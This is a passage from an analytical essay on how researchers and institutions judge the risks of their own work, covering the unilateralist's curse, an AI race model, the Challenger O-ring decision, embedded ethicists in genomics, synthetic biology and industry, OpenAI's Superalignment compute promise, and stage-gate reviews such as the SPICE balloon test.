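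Sokolowska and Sleboda (2015), in *The Inverse Relation Between Risks and Benefits*, found that experts did better than students when science understood the hazard well. Expertise did not help with new and poorly understood hazards, such as stem cell research at the time. Affect also influenced people's general judgements of risk and benefit, but not their judgements of specific ones. This suggests that the inventors of a new technology are more reliable when asked about a particular way it could hurt someone than when asked whether it is broadly safe.

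### The most optimistic team goes first

A dangerous project can go ahead even if no one is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people or groups who could each start a project alone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the project's value differ. Those who think it harmful hold back, but the one with the highest estimate goes ahead.

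Suppose the project's true value is −1, meaning that it would do more harm than good. Each team's estimate contains a random error, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1. The probability p of such an error is 16%. If N teams make independent estimates, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

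P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With five teams, the chance that at least one judges the project worthwhile is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten it is 82%. The mean of five estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest of the five is about +0.16 on average, so the team that decides the matter typically judges the project slightly worthwhile.

Teams in the same field are rarely independent, though. They have read the same papers and trained in the same laboratories, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of the five teams have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that at least one goes ahead falls from 58% to about 41%. If the errors are identical, it falls to 16%, the same as for a single team. The curse is therefore weaker in a close-knit field than the simple formula implies. But agreement among such teams is also weaker evidence of safety. Five laboratories that share a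 mistaken assumption will all call a project safe, and a sixth opinion from the same background would add no information.

Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much more cautious each team should be. They assume that harmful and beneficial projects are equally common, with true values that follow the same bell curve as the errors. Each team should then act only if it estimates the project's value at 0.54 or more when there are two teams, and at 1 or more when there are four. With four teams, this reduces the chance that somebody starts the project worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. A project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time, because only one of the four teams has to be convinced.

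Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the synthesis of horsepox was a real case of the unilateralist's curse, since it takes only one scientist in a hundred to do what the other 99 would leave alone. The virologist David Evans and his colleague Ryan Noyce, working in Canada, ordered pieces of DNA for about $100,000 and had assembled infectious horsepox by the summer of 2016. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox, and critics feared that the method could help someone recreate smallpox.

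Seth Lederman, whose company paid for the work, told NPR (2018) that the team followed all the Canadian rules but perhaps spent less time on the implications than people might think, because success had seemed so unlikely. But a low chance of success makes harm less likely without reducing how much harm the project would do if it worked. Lederman also said that he would not have wanted to synthesise the virus if he had known a natural sample was available. If so, talking to the right people beforehand might have prevented the project, even if nobody persuaded him that it was dangerous.

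Many fields already have protections against the unilateralist's curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a chemist whose computer search turns up a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The chemist should pass it on, because drug development has many later stages for finding side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, in poorly regulated fields and for rare disasters, where no later stage would catch a mistake. He criticises researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them. When challenged, they tended to rely on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities closely matched their own, methods that science had developed for much smaller risks.

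### Racing a rival

Competition gives researchers a reason to hurry even if they agree on the risks. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured its effect in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps objective measures of each structure's quality, and dates that Hill and Stein could use to tell how long a team had worked.

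In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein in advance to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competing teams, and those teams finished faster and produced lower-quality structures. Because important proteins may also be harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked separately at structural genomics groups, large projects whose scientists had less to gain from publishing first. In those groups, the link between a protein's promise and poor quality was much weaker, which suggests that competition was at least partly responsible for the lower quality.

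Their companion study, *Scooped!*, estimated that teams beaten to publication received about 20% fewer citations and were about 18% less likely to publish in a leading journal. These losses are far smaller than in a winner-take-all race, but they were apparently enough to make people rush. A poor protein structure does little damage and can be improved later, so these studies are only indirect evidence about safety. But if scientists cut corners on the result itself, they may well also cut them on precautions that do nothing to improve it.

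*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams also have different aims, and a number called enmity, e, measures how much they mind losing. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to do so itself, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

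If every team knows everyone's skill, the leading team can maintain a safety level no higher than its lead divided by e. If it chose a higher level, the second team would do better to cut its own safety and overtake it. More rivals make a large lead less likely. The table covers the case in which e = 1 and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Probability of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
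|---|---|---|
| No team knows any team's skill, even its own | 50% | 80% |
| Every team knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that knowledge of the teams' positions makes a race more dangerous. A team that doesn't know its position will choose a moderate level of safety, since it may be well ahead. Once the teams can see that the race is close, the leader has to give up nearly all its precautions to stay in front. The danger falls when skill matters more than risk-taking, and it falls sharply when the teams are less hostile. If two teams that don't know their positions each value a rival's safe success half as much as their own, both choose complete safety.

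These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Real companies have to obey laws, can make agreements and may find that some safety work speeds them up. Every team in the model also knows exactly how dangerous its choices are, so none underestimates the risk. Each team accepts the risk because it counts losing the race as a serious harm, though everyone else has little reason to see that loss the same way. In practice, competition and underestimation of risk probably combine, because a team that feels it must hurry strongly wants to believe that hurrying is safe.

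### Challenger and the acceptable flaw

Organisations can also get used to a danger, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Her book is about the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Under the original design, the gas should not have damaged these rings. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, calculated that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal the joint, and there was a second ring behind it. They therefore classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with more damage, and sometimes with soot that had blown past the first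 ring, they analysed that too and accepted it.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to treat as normal something it used to regard as a departure from its own standards. She found that people mostly followed NASA's procedures and recorded their reasons. Each step was small and was supported by an analysis, and the shuttle kept returning safely. Her account differs from the popular one, in which managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule.

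The shuttle's early safe returns were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had a 1 in 50 chance of ending in disaster, there would still be about a 62% chance that the first 24 would all succeed. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, a rate much closer to the engineers' estimate.

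On the evening before the launch, with unusual cold forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that the rings might stiffen and fail to seal. They recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, which had also had the worst leak past a first ring. NASA's managers replied that a ring had leaked on a warm flight too, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. Thiokol's staff then talked privately. Jerald Mason, a senior manager, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then recommended launching, over the objections of the engineers who knew the joint best.

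One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but at that meeting they had to prove beyond doubt that it was not. They couldn't, because they had only a few worrying flights and a plausible explanation. Under the normal rule, the same evidence would probably have been enough to delay the launch.

They also left out some of their best evidence. The discussion focused on flights with damaged rings, and among those flights temperature seemed to make little difference. When the commission later included the undamaged flights, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch had also overlooked this comparison, so motivated reasoning cannot be the whole explanation.

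Vaughan's explanation fits Challenger well, but it comes from a single case, which people studied because it ended in disaster. Engineers often accept small departures from a design, usually with good reason, and researchers rarely study the ones that do no harm. We therefore do not know how often normalization leads to an accident.

### "Technically sweet"

People often quote J. Robert Oppenheimer to show that scientists cannot resist an attractive problem: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that people argue about what to do with it only after the technical success. He said this at his 1954 security clearance hearing, while explaining a change in his attitude to the hydrogen bomb.

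In 1949 Oppenheimer chaired a committee that advised the US government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. The design available at the time looked unlikely to work. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better one, and Oppenheimer's opposition faded. He testified that he could not imagine the committee writing its report in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it knew in 1951. The new design made the bomb no less terrible, but the moral objection seems to have carried the most weight when the bomb looked unlikely to work.

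Oppenheimer's change of mind can be read more favourably. If the bomb was easy to build, the Soviet Union could probably build it too, which was a reason to reconsider American policy. He was also defending himself against suspicions that he had obstructed the programme, so it helped him to describe his change of mind as what any scientist would have done. Not every scientist went ahead. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a chain reaction might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. He later joined the atomic bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and left after concluding that he had overestimated that threat.

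### When optimism is right

Researchers may be eager because their project is good. They often know more about it than their critics do. Even if they estimate its risks accurately, they can seem complacent to people who know less, as some toxicologists probably did to the public in their views of chemicals. Armstrong notes that a market economy depends on people who pursue ideas that most others think worthless. Most of these people are wrong, but everyone can benefit from the few who are right.

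Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", by which people who could act alone should hold back enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. People who defied the majority have done a great deal of good. Perhaps the principle is best kept for irreversible projects, since a society can learn from most other mistakes.

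Delay also does harm. If a new treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, delaying it six months for a review leads to 5,000 avoidable deaths unless the reviewers find something important. The curse applies equally to people who can block a project. Suppose five reviewers assess a project whose true value is +1, with the same errors as before, and any of them can veto it. They will wrongly stop it 58% of the time. An organisation that responds to every accident by adding another person with a veto will eventually stop much of its best work.

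A safety specialist whose salary and reputation depend on finding dangers has a directional goal, just as an inventor does. People will blame an assessor who approves something that kills, but seldom one who delays something useful, because no one can name the patients it would have saved. In the experiment by Efendic and colleagues, reading about high risks lowered the judged benefits of a technology by about one point, the largest of the four effects tested. Someone who reads accident reports all day may come to underestimate a technology's benefits as much as its inventors underestimate its risks.

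### A remedy for each cause

To counter motivated reasoning, a project needs a judge who does not care what the answer is, or rules that the researchers set before they know it. Registering a plan in advance served this purpose in the heart trials, and a safety team could write down which test result would make it stop. Telling people that they will have to justify their judgement can also make them reason more carefully, but in Philip Tetlock's experiments, which Kunda describes, this worked only if they knew before they saw the evidence. Kunda suspected that it might backfire for people who already want a particular answer, because they would put more effort into defending it. Premortems and devil's advocates are other ways to try to get people to ask the missing questions.

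Asking about specific harms should help counter the affect heuristic. General enthusiasm is less likely to sway the answer to "How could a patient who wears this device at home get hurt?" than the answer to "Is it safe?". One group could also assess the benefits and another the risks, so that the same feelings do not influence both judgments.

Neither method would do much about the unilateralist's curse, since the teams in the example already reason without bias. They lack the opinions of those who considered the project and held back. A team should therefore find out who else could have done the work and why they didn't, and demand a larger expected benefit if many declined. If the teams can't talk to each other, they can follow a rule for who decides. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse* that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias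 towards action, though they prefer to rely on laws and existing institutions.

An assessor inside one team can do little alone in a race, because a team that slows down may lose to a less careful one. The remedy has to change what competitors stand to gain, through regulation that binds all of them, an agreement between them, or a smaller reward for coming first. For example, the journal *PLOS Biology* announced in 2018 that it would consider papers submitted up to six months after a competing team had published the same finding.

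To counter normalization, an organisation needs limits written down before the first exception, and a rule that those who want to go ahead must show that doing so is safe. It also needs someone who can still recognise the flaw. This may have to be a newcomer or an outsider, since an assessor who has sat through every earlier exception may have got used to them too.

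## Ethicists and safety staff inside the research team

Premise 2 was that assessors close to the work learn things sooner than outsiders do, while there is still time to act. Embedded assessors, who are ethicists, social scientists or safety specialists working inside the research team, should be the best example. They may hear about a hazardous procedure months before anyone publishes it. It is harder to establish whether they learn anything important and whether they can do much about it.

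### The Human Genome Project's ethics programme

The first large experiment in pairing ethicists with a research project funded them from the project's budget but did not place them in its laboratories. In October 1988 James Watson, who led the genome work at the US National Institutes of Health, answered a reporter's question by announcing that 3 to 5% of the budget would pay for studies of the work's ethical, legal and social implications. Juengst (1996) writes in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* that this surprised Congress as much as the scientists, although many people think Congress imposed it. He ran the programme from 1990 to 1994, so he knew it well and had reasons to defend it.

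The programme mostly gave grants to university scholars, who studied genetic privacy, discrimination by insurers, and when doctors should offer new tests. It did not pay anyone to ask whether the genome project was a good use of public money. When a workshop ranked the policy questions in 1991, that one received no priority. Two of the programme's early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, were not surprised, because a project is a poor sponsor for an independent judgement of its worth. Some bioethicists complained that the grants drew their colleagues' attention "downstream", away from the project and towards its applications.

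An advisory working group was more ambitious. It set up task forces on privacy and insurance and wanted to influence policy directly. In early 1996 Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. The sociologist Troy Duster, who stood in for her, asked for independence from the genome centre and suggested splitting the money equally between the science and its social consequences. Collins replied that the group's autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission. After an outside review recommended restructuring the group, its remaining members resigned. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) leaves open whether Collins meant to curb the group's independence.

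Andrews, who was hardly neutral by then, later reported Watson as saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". He may have been joking, and the programme did get things done. Dolan and colleagues credit it with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms for genetic studies and rules for sharing data. Juengst considered its work on how geneticists should conduct their own research its greatest practical success, although this was not on the original agenda. The criticism that the programme studied consequences without steering the science is a little too harsh, because the programme changed how geneticists treated volunteers and their data. But it probably had little effect on which science they pursued.

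### Twelve weeks in a laboratory

Erik Fisher spent 33 months as an "embedded humanist" in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado at Boulder. In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham called this approach governance from within. "Midstream" refers to the research itself, which falls between the funding decisions upstream and the use of the results downstream, and "modulation" means small adjustments to its course. Fisher later developed a shorter version, Socio-Technical Integration Research, in which a visitor spends about twelve weeks with a laboratory.

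The visitor begins by interviewing each researcher about the purpose of the work, who makes the decisions and what social or ethical issues it raises. They then watch experiments, attend meetings and sit down regularly with each researcher to discuss a decision that the researcher is about to make. They go through it under four heads:

1. Opportunity: what is there to decide?
2. Considerations: what bears on the decision, including cost, safety, a supervisor's wishes and the people it might affect?
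3. Alternatives: what else could the researcher do?
4. Outcomes: which option will the researcher probably choose, and what would follow from it?

They can return to any of these during the discussion. The visitor checks their notes with the researcher and, after the last session, repeats the opening interview to see which answers have changed.

*Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) describes a research decision in Boulder in terms of opportunity, considerations, alternatives and outcomes. The opportunity arose when a researcher wondered whether carbon nanotubes would grow inside a thin fibre. The researcher knew of no application but saw no reason not to try, and worried about the fibre's size and properties. Nanotubes need a catalyst to grow. The researcher could at first think only of ferrocene, an iron compound, but then suggested ferrofluid, a liquid with tiny magnetic particles suspended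 in it. The ferrocene experiment failed, but the ferrofluid one worked and also let the researcher avoid ferrocene, which was "messy". A doctoral dissertation from August 2007 describes nanotubes grown with ferrofluid in fibres as narrow as 50 micrometres.

The same researcher also changed how the laboratory disposed of waste, altered the experimental setup and wrote safety rules. The choice of catalyst is a fair example of what an insider can learn, since an ethics board would probably never have heard about it. But it was an easy case because the cleaner catalyst was also the one that worked, so the researcher gave up nothing for safety. Of the three people Fisher followed, only this researcher changed their practices.

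### What changed, and compared with what

Fisher then coordinated 30 such studies in 13 countries. In his final report to the US National Science Foundation, he wrote that researchers came to see their work differently in 93% of the studies and made practical adjustments in 66%. He also compared the studies in which the visitor had used the four headings to structure the conversations with those in which the visitor had not.

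| | Used the four heads (22 studies) | Did not (8 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers discussed the social side of their work | 95% | 50% |
| Researchers adjusted their practices | 90% | 0% |

All 11 studies that used the heads frequently recorded an adjustment, which leaves about nine of the 11 that used them infrequently.

These differences are large, but the visitors chose whether to follow the method. They may have gone through the questions every week where researchers welcomed them and given up where researchers kept them at a distance. Welcoming researchers would presumably have been readier to change anyway. The visitors also recorded the changes themselves, and nobody else judged whether these made the work safer. In one laboratory, for instance, the researchers shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, which is useful but may have nothing to do with risk.

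Visitors often found that researchers did not think they made decisions. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports that one laboratory director told the political scientist Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." Later, a researcher in the same study said during the exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!" These remarks support premise 2 more directly than the percentages do. If an outside reviewer had asked that laboratory for a list of its decisions, the director might honestly have said that there were none. Conley also learned some of the genetic techniques, which helped her win the researchers' trust and ask better questions.

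For *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) worked with four doctoral students in molecular biology, two in Delft in the Netherlands and two in Tempe, Arizona, for 8 to 12 hours a week. A comparison group of four other students had only the opening and closing interviews. He asked ordinary questions about what he saw, such as why someone had locked a freezer or whether the cells would survive in a lake, and these led to discussions of patents, exaggerated grant proposals and the misuse of synthetic biology. He concluded that the students learned to solve problems within their usual values and, more importantly, to question those values. With only four students in each group, one thoughtful or talkative person could have changed the result. The comparison group also didn't receive the twelve weeks of friendly attention, so the comparison cannot show whether the method itself mattered.

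Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried the method with five researchers at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees, and added an economic perspective to the social and technical ones. At first, the lead geneticist could not name an ethical issue he had met in the past year, but three months later he readily mentioned objections to genetically modified organisms. Four of the five researchers initially regarded the conversations as an extra, but all five came to see them as part of their job.

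The geneticist also changed his behavior. DSM's business department had stopped him from presenting a poster at a conference, and after discussing this he decided to lobby for permission next time. He got it, partly by arguing that DSM's process was greener than a rival's. Flipse and colleagues count this as a social consideration entering a research decision, but the argument was also good marketing, and the visitor had meanwhile raised the matter with the executives himself. The study had no comparison group, and Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned to give the answers they thought the visitor wanted, or may have gone back to their old habits when he left.

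More recent work has the same limits. For *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026) recruited five researchers in Germany, one of whom dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. One of the other four first named only project partners and companies as having a stake in the work, and later added people in public spaces. This shows a change only in what the researcher said in interviews, and the study had no comparison group.

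A visitor who follows Fisher's method is also supposed to avoid introducing their own values or suggestions. This makes the visitor less threatening and lets researchers discover for themselves what they care about. But a visitor who thinks an experiment is dangerous needs to be able to say so.

### Ethicists who give advice

In 2020, Stuart McLennan, Alena Buyx and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich proposed a more outspoken role for ethicists, which they called "embedded ethics". An ethicist joins a project at the planning stage, meets the developers regularly, and helps them analyse and resolve ethical problems as they arise. The ethicists on the PhysioMio rehabilitation device worked in much the same way. The Munich group has used the approach mainly for medical AI and robotics.

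*Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2025), by Theresa Willem and colleagues, describes the methods they used in healthcare AI projects, including observing developers, interviewing patients, holding workshops and analysing data for bias. If a program for recognising skin disease were trained on few pictures of dark skin, for example, an ethicist who noticed during development could ask the team to collect more. If the problem were noticed only after a hospital had bought the program, the hospital would have to work around the fault or stop using it.

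Willem and colleagues evaluated their own work. They could explain which methods suited which problems, but they did not compare similar projects with and without an ethicist, so we cannot know from their experience how many faults the developers would have found on their own.

Some evidence from industry suggests that the timing of assessment matters. *Learning to do responsible innovation in industry* (van de Poel, Asveld and colleagues, 2020) describes a European project that introduced responsible innovation in eight companies. In one pilot, the developers analysed their product's environmental impact only at the end of development, too late to improve the design. But one partner's commercial priorities had also made the products less sustainable than they could have been. An earlier analysis would have revealed this sooner, though the partner might still have refused to change its priorities.

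Alternatively, scientists can assess the safety and ethics of their own work, with advice from specialists. *Implementing Responsible Innovation* describes a British research hub that required applicants for its internal funding to explain how they would handle such questions. This is cheaper than placing an ethicist in every team, and the scientists already know the technical details. But it relies on the people whose judgement premise 1 gives reason to doubt.

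### SynBERC and the Human Brain Project

In 2006 the US National Science Foundation funded SynBERC, a synthetic biology centre led from the University of California, Berkeley. The anthropologist Paul Rabinow became one of the leaders of Human Practices, one of the centre's main divisions. Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett wanted to avoid the limits of the genome programme. They hoped to work with the biologists on what the research was for and how to carry it out, instead of studying its consequences afterwards.

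The collaboration went badly. In *Designing Human Practices* (2012), Rabinow and Bennett describe biologists who were often polite but indifferent and mainly wanted help with public acceptance and safety rules. The biologists could ignore the group without harming their careers. By 2011 the centre had replaced Rabinow as head of Human Practices with Drew Endy, a bioengineer. Rabinow accused his colleagues of neglecting the risk that someone might misuse their work. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, disagreed, and critics of the group thought it had produced too little of practical use.

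The book gives only one side of a dispute, so we should be careful about blaming the biologists. It is hard to act on a question like "What is this research for?", and a laboratory may reasonably prefer someone who can tell it which DNA orders to screen. But if Rabinow was right, he discovered a serious problem early because he worked inside the centre, and he still had no means of correcting it.

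The Human Brain Project, which the European Union funded from 2013 to 2023, had a division for ethics and society, a laboratory in London that studied possible futures, and "ethics rapporteurs" who carried questions from the scientific divisions to the ethicists. Despite these arrangements, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter in July 2014 threatening to boycott the project because they thought its aims too narrow and its management too closed. A mediation committee largely agreed with them, and the project changed its leadership. The ethicists had no authority over the choice of scientific aims, which was the critics' main concern.

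European funding rules limited the project's research to civilian purposes. In a 2018 opinion, the project's ethics researchers argued that this safeguard was not enough, because security services and armed forces could still use the findings. They were probably right, since the project published much of its work openly. The project could train its scientists and review its partnerships, but it could not control what readers did with the results.

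### Absorbed, or only for show

Critics suspect that embedded assessors come to think like the people they study, or that organisations employ them mainly to look responsible. Opponents of the genome project called its ethics programme a screen of "ethical smoke" behind which the science could speed up, and an attempt to buy off potential critics.

The studies of embedded assessors give some support to both suspicions. Flipse and colleagues point out that the visiting assessor always depends on the goodwill of researchers and, in a company, of managers. More criticism than they will tolerate could end the visit. Several of the changes at DSM also served the company's reputation, and Flipse and colleagues warn that without room for critical inquiry, the method would be only a public relations tool.

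Juengst replied that critics without funding have biases too, since they may be disappointed at failing to win a grant or proud of having refused to apply for one. He suggested watching for systematic differences between the opinions of funded and unfunded scholars. The programme, which one geneticist said "feeds the dogs that bite it", had also paid for work critical of the genome project, such as Dorothy Nelkin's analysis of the metaphors that geneticists used to promote the project.

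This is a good answer for grant holders. Nelkin had a university post, and the genome project could not dismiss her. It is a weaker answer for someone inside the organisation, as Andrews and Rabinow discovered. But one of the DSM researchers said the visitor could not have contributed as a complete outsider. Assessors may have to give up some independence to hear about decisions early, in which case it makes sense for an outsider to check the same work too.

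### Ethics and safety staff in companies

An employee's position is more precarious than a guest's. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), by Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin, Andrew Smart and Riitta Katila, is based on interviews with technology workers responsible for AI ethics. Companies had announced principles, but the workers found it hard to get anyone to act on them. Product teams cared about launch dates, and managers rewarded what they could measure, but ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers relied on for information. Those who raised a problem often put their careers at some risk.

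The interviews are dated, because they describe companies before the largest safety teams existed. The interviewees also had reason to be frustrated, and a product manager might have given a different account. But later events at Microsoft were consistent with what they described. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that the company had laid off its ethics and society team, which once had about 30 members. A manager had earlier told the team that its work would continue in the product groups. A company that says it is embedding its assessors may therefore be bringing them closer to the work or closing their department.

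In a later study, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), Nur Ahmed and colleagues analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations. They found that most AI firms published little or no research on the ethical and social aspects of AI, and that company patents rarely cited such research from any source. Publications are an imperfect measure, since a company may keep good safety work confidential. Still, these results make it less likely that Ali and colleagues happened to interview an unhappy minority.

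Safety specialists at AI companies have sometimes had more influence than ethicists, because engineers could use what they made. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them from safety teams, showed that an AI system could learn a task from human judgements of its behaviour. Companies later used this technique to make chatbots more helpful and less offensive, and it contributed to the success of ChatGPT. Because the safety researchers' work also made the product more attractive to customers, this case, like that of the catalyst in Boulder, provides little evidence of what happens when safety and progress conflict.

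### The share of money and computing power

An organisation's spending on assessment is one sign of how seriously it takes the work. Dolan and colleagues give figures for several genetics programmes, which appear below with OpenAI's best-known promise.

| Programme | Share for ethics or safety |
|---|---|
| US genome institute, 2021 | 5.3% of its outside research budget ($23 million of $437 million) |
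| Dutch genomics, 2001 | 4% of €189 million, or about €7.6 million |
| Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes | 2–5% |
| OpenAI, promised in July 2023 | 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years |

The rows measure different things because the genetics programmes paid for scholars, who need salaries and little equipment, while OpenAI offered computing power for experiments on AI models. A small sum can also have a large effect if its recipients have influence.

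OpenAI made its promise to Superalignment, a new team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that was meant to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power secured by July 2023. If a company sets aside a fifth of its current computing power and its total then doubles every year, the share falls to 10% after one year and 2.5% after three.

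OpenAI's team apparently did not receive even this much compute. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI closed the team less than a year after announcing it and said that it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Transformer counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly dismissed over alleged leaks.

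AI companies seldom publish comparable figures, and a percentage would be hard to interpret without knowing what they counted as safety work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, for example, is safety work but also part of making a product that a company can sell. The genome institute's share is easier to check because Congress required it in 1993 to spend at least 5% of its budget on ethical and legal questions, and anyone can compare its accounts with the law. OpenAI's 20% was a voluntary promise, and outsiders learned how it turned out mainly from departing employees.

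## Reviews that work must pass before it continues

Rabinow could not make the biologists at SynBERC act on his warnings, and OpenAI's Superalignment team could not make the company provide the computing power it had promised. Assessors have more power when the work cannot continue without them. A stage gate is a point, agreed in advance, where a project stops until it passes a review.

Manufacturers used stage gates before ethicists did. Robert Cooper, a Canadian specialist in product development, popularised the name around 1990 for a way of dropping weak products before too much was spent on developing them. At each gate, the project team submits an agreed set of documents, and senior managers assess them against agreed criteria. The managers then decide whether to continue the project, abandon it, put it on hold, or send it back to repeat the last stage. The criteria mostly concern whether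 the product will work and sell. A safety or ethics review can use the same procedure with different criteria.

Suppose the Munich engineers wanted a gate before any stroke patient took their rehabilitation device home. The plan to send it home would trigger the review. The engineers would have to decide what evidence to require (perhaps results from supervised use and a list of the ways a patient alone could get hurt), who would judge it, and what would happen if the judges were not satisfied. A mistake about any of these, including the trigger, could make the gate fail. For example, a review held after the first patients had taken the device home would be too late to protect them, however good the judges were.

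### SPICE: a balloon, a hose and some water

In 2010 British research councils funded SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering). Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth for a year or two by putting particles high in the air, where they reflect sunlight, and the project's scientists wanted to know whether people could do the same on purpose. They did most of their work in laboratories and with computer models, but the engineers also planned a field test at a disused airfield in Norfolk. A balloon would hold up a hose one kilometre long while they pumped a little water through it. A real system would have to reach a height of about 20 kilometres.

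The councils required the test to pass a stage gate before it could go ahead. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten describe what happened in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), the paper that gave responsible innovation its four parts. They were partly judging their own work, since Macnaghten chaired the review panel and Owen had helped to design the process. The panel met in June 2011 and considered five criteria.

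| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The team has identified the main risks of the test, manages them and can show that they are acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team will explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly, so that people can have a balanced discussion | More work needed |
| The team has described future applications and impacts, and has a way to review them as new information appears | More work needed |
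| The team has a way to find out what the public and interested groups think of those applications and impacts | More work needed |

An ordinary safety review would have considered only the first two criteria in the table and approved the test, because the panel agreed that spraying water from a hose is harmless. The other three criteria concerned the test's purpose. Success would bring a method of altering the world's climate slightly closer, so the panel wanted the team to study the social and ethical questions and talk to interested groups before going further.

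In September 2011 the councils postponed the test, which the team had planned for October. By then, dozens of campaign groups were demanding its cancellation. The project's leader, Matthew Watson of the University of Bristol, called it off in May 2012 for two main reasons. There were no agreed rules for such experiments, and it had emerged that two people connected with the project, one of them a member of the team, had applied for a patent on a similar delivery system before the project began. Watson and his colleagues had wanted the research to serve the public good, and the patent application raised the suspicion that somebody would profit. The laboratory and modelling work continued.

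The gate therefore delayed the test but did not cancel it. None of the five criteria covered patents, and the panel does not seem to have discovered this one. Still, without the gate, the engineers would probably have flown the balloon in October 2011, before the conflict of interest came out. It is harder to say whether the delay was worthwhile. Those who think climate engineering may one day be necessary could reasonably complain that a harmless test of a hose was held up because of what anyone might later do with the technology. But the councils lost only one small part of the project, and it is easier to argue about a technology's purposes before it works than after.

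### An ethics review that holds back the grant

SPICE had its own panel, but providing one for every research grant would be too expensive. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is a cheaper arrangement that covers the long-range effects on society that American ethics boards leave aside. *Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a large programme of grants for AI research.

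The programme first chooses proposals on their scientific merit. The researchers then write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society and to groups within it, and explain how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes or a conversation. The university does not release the money until this process is complete.

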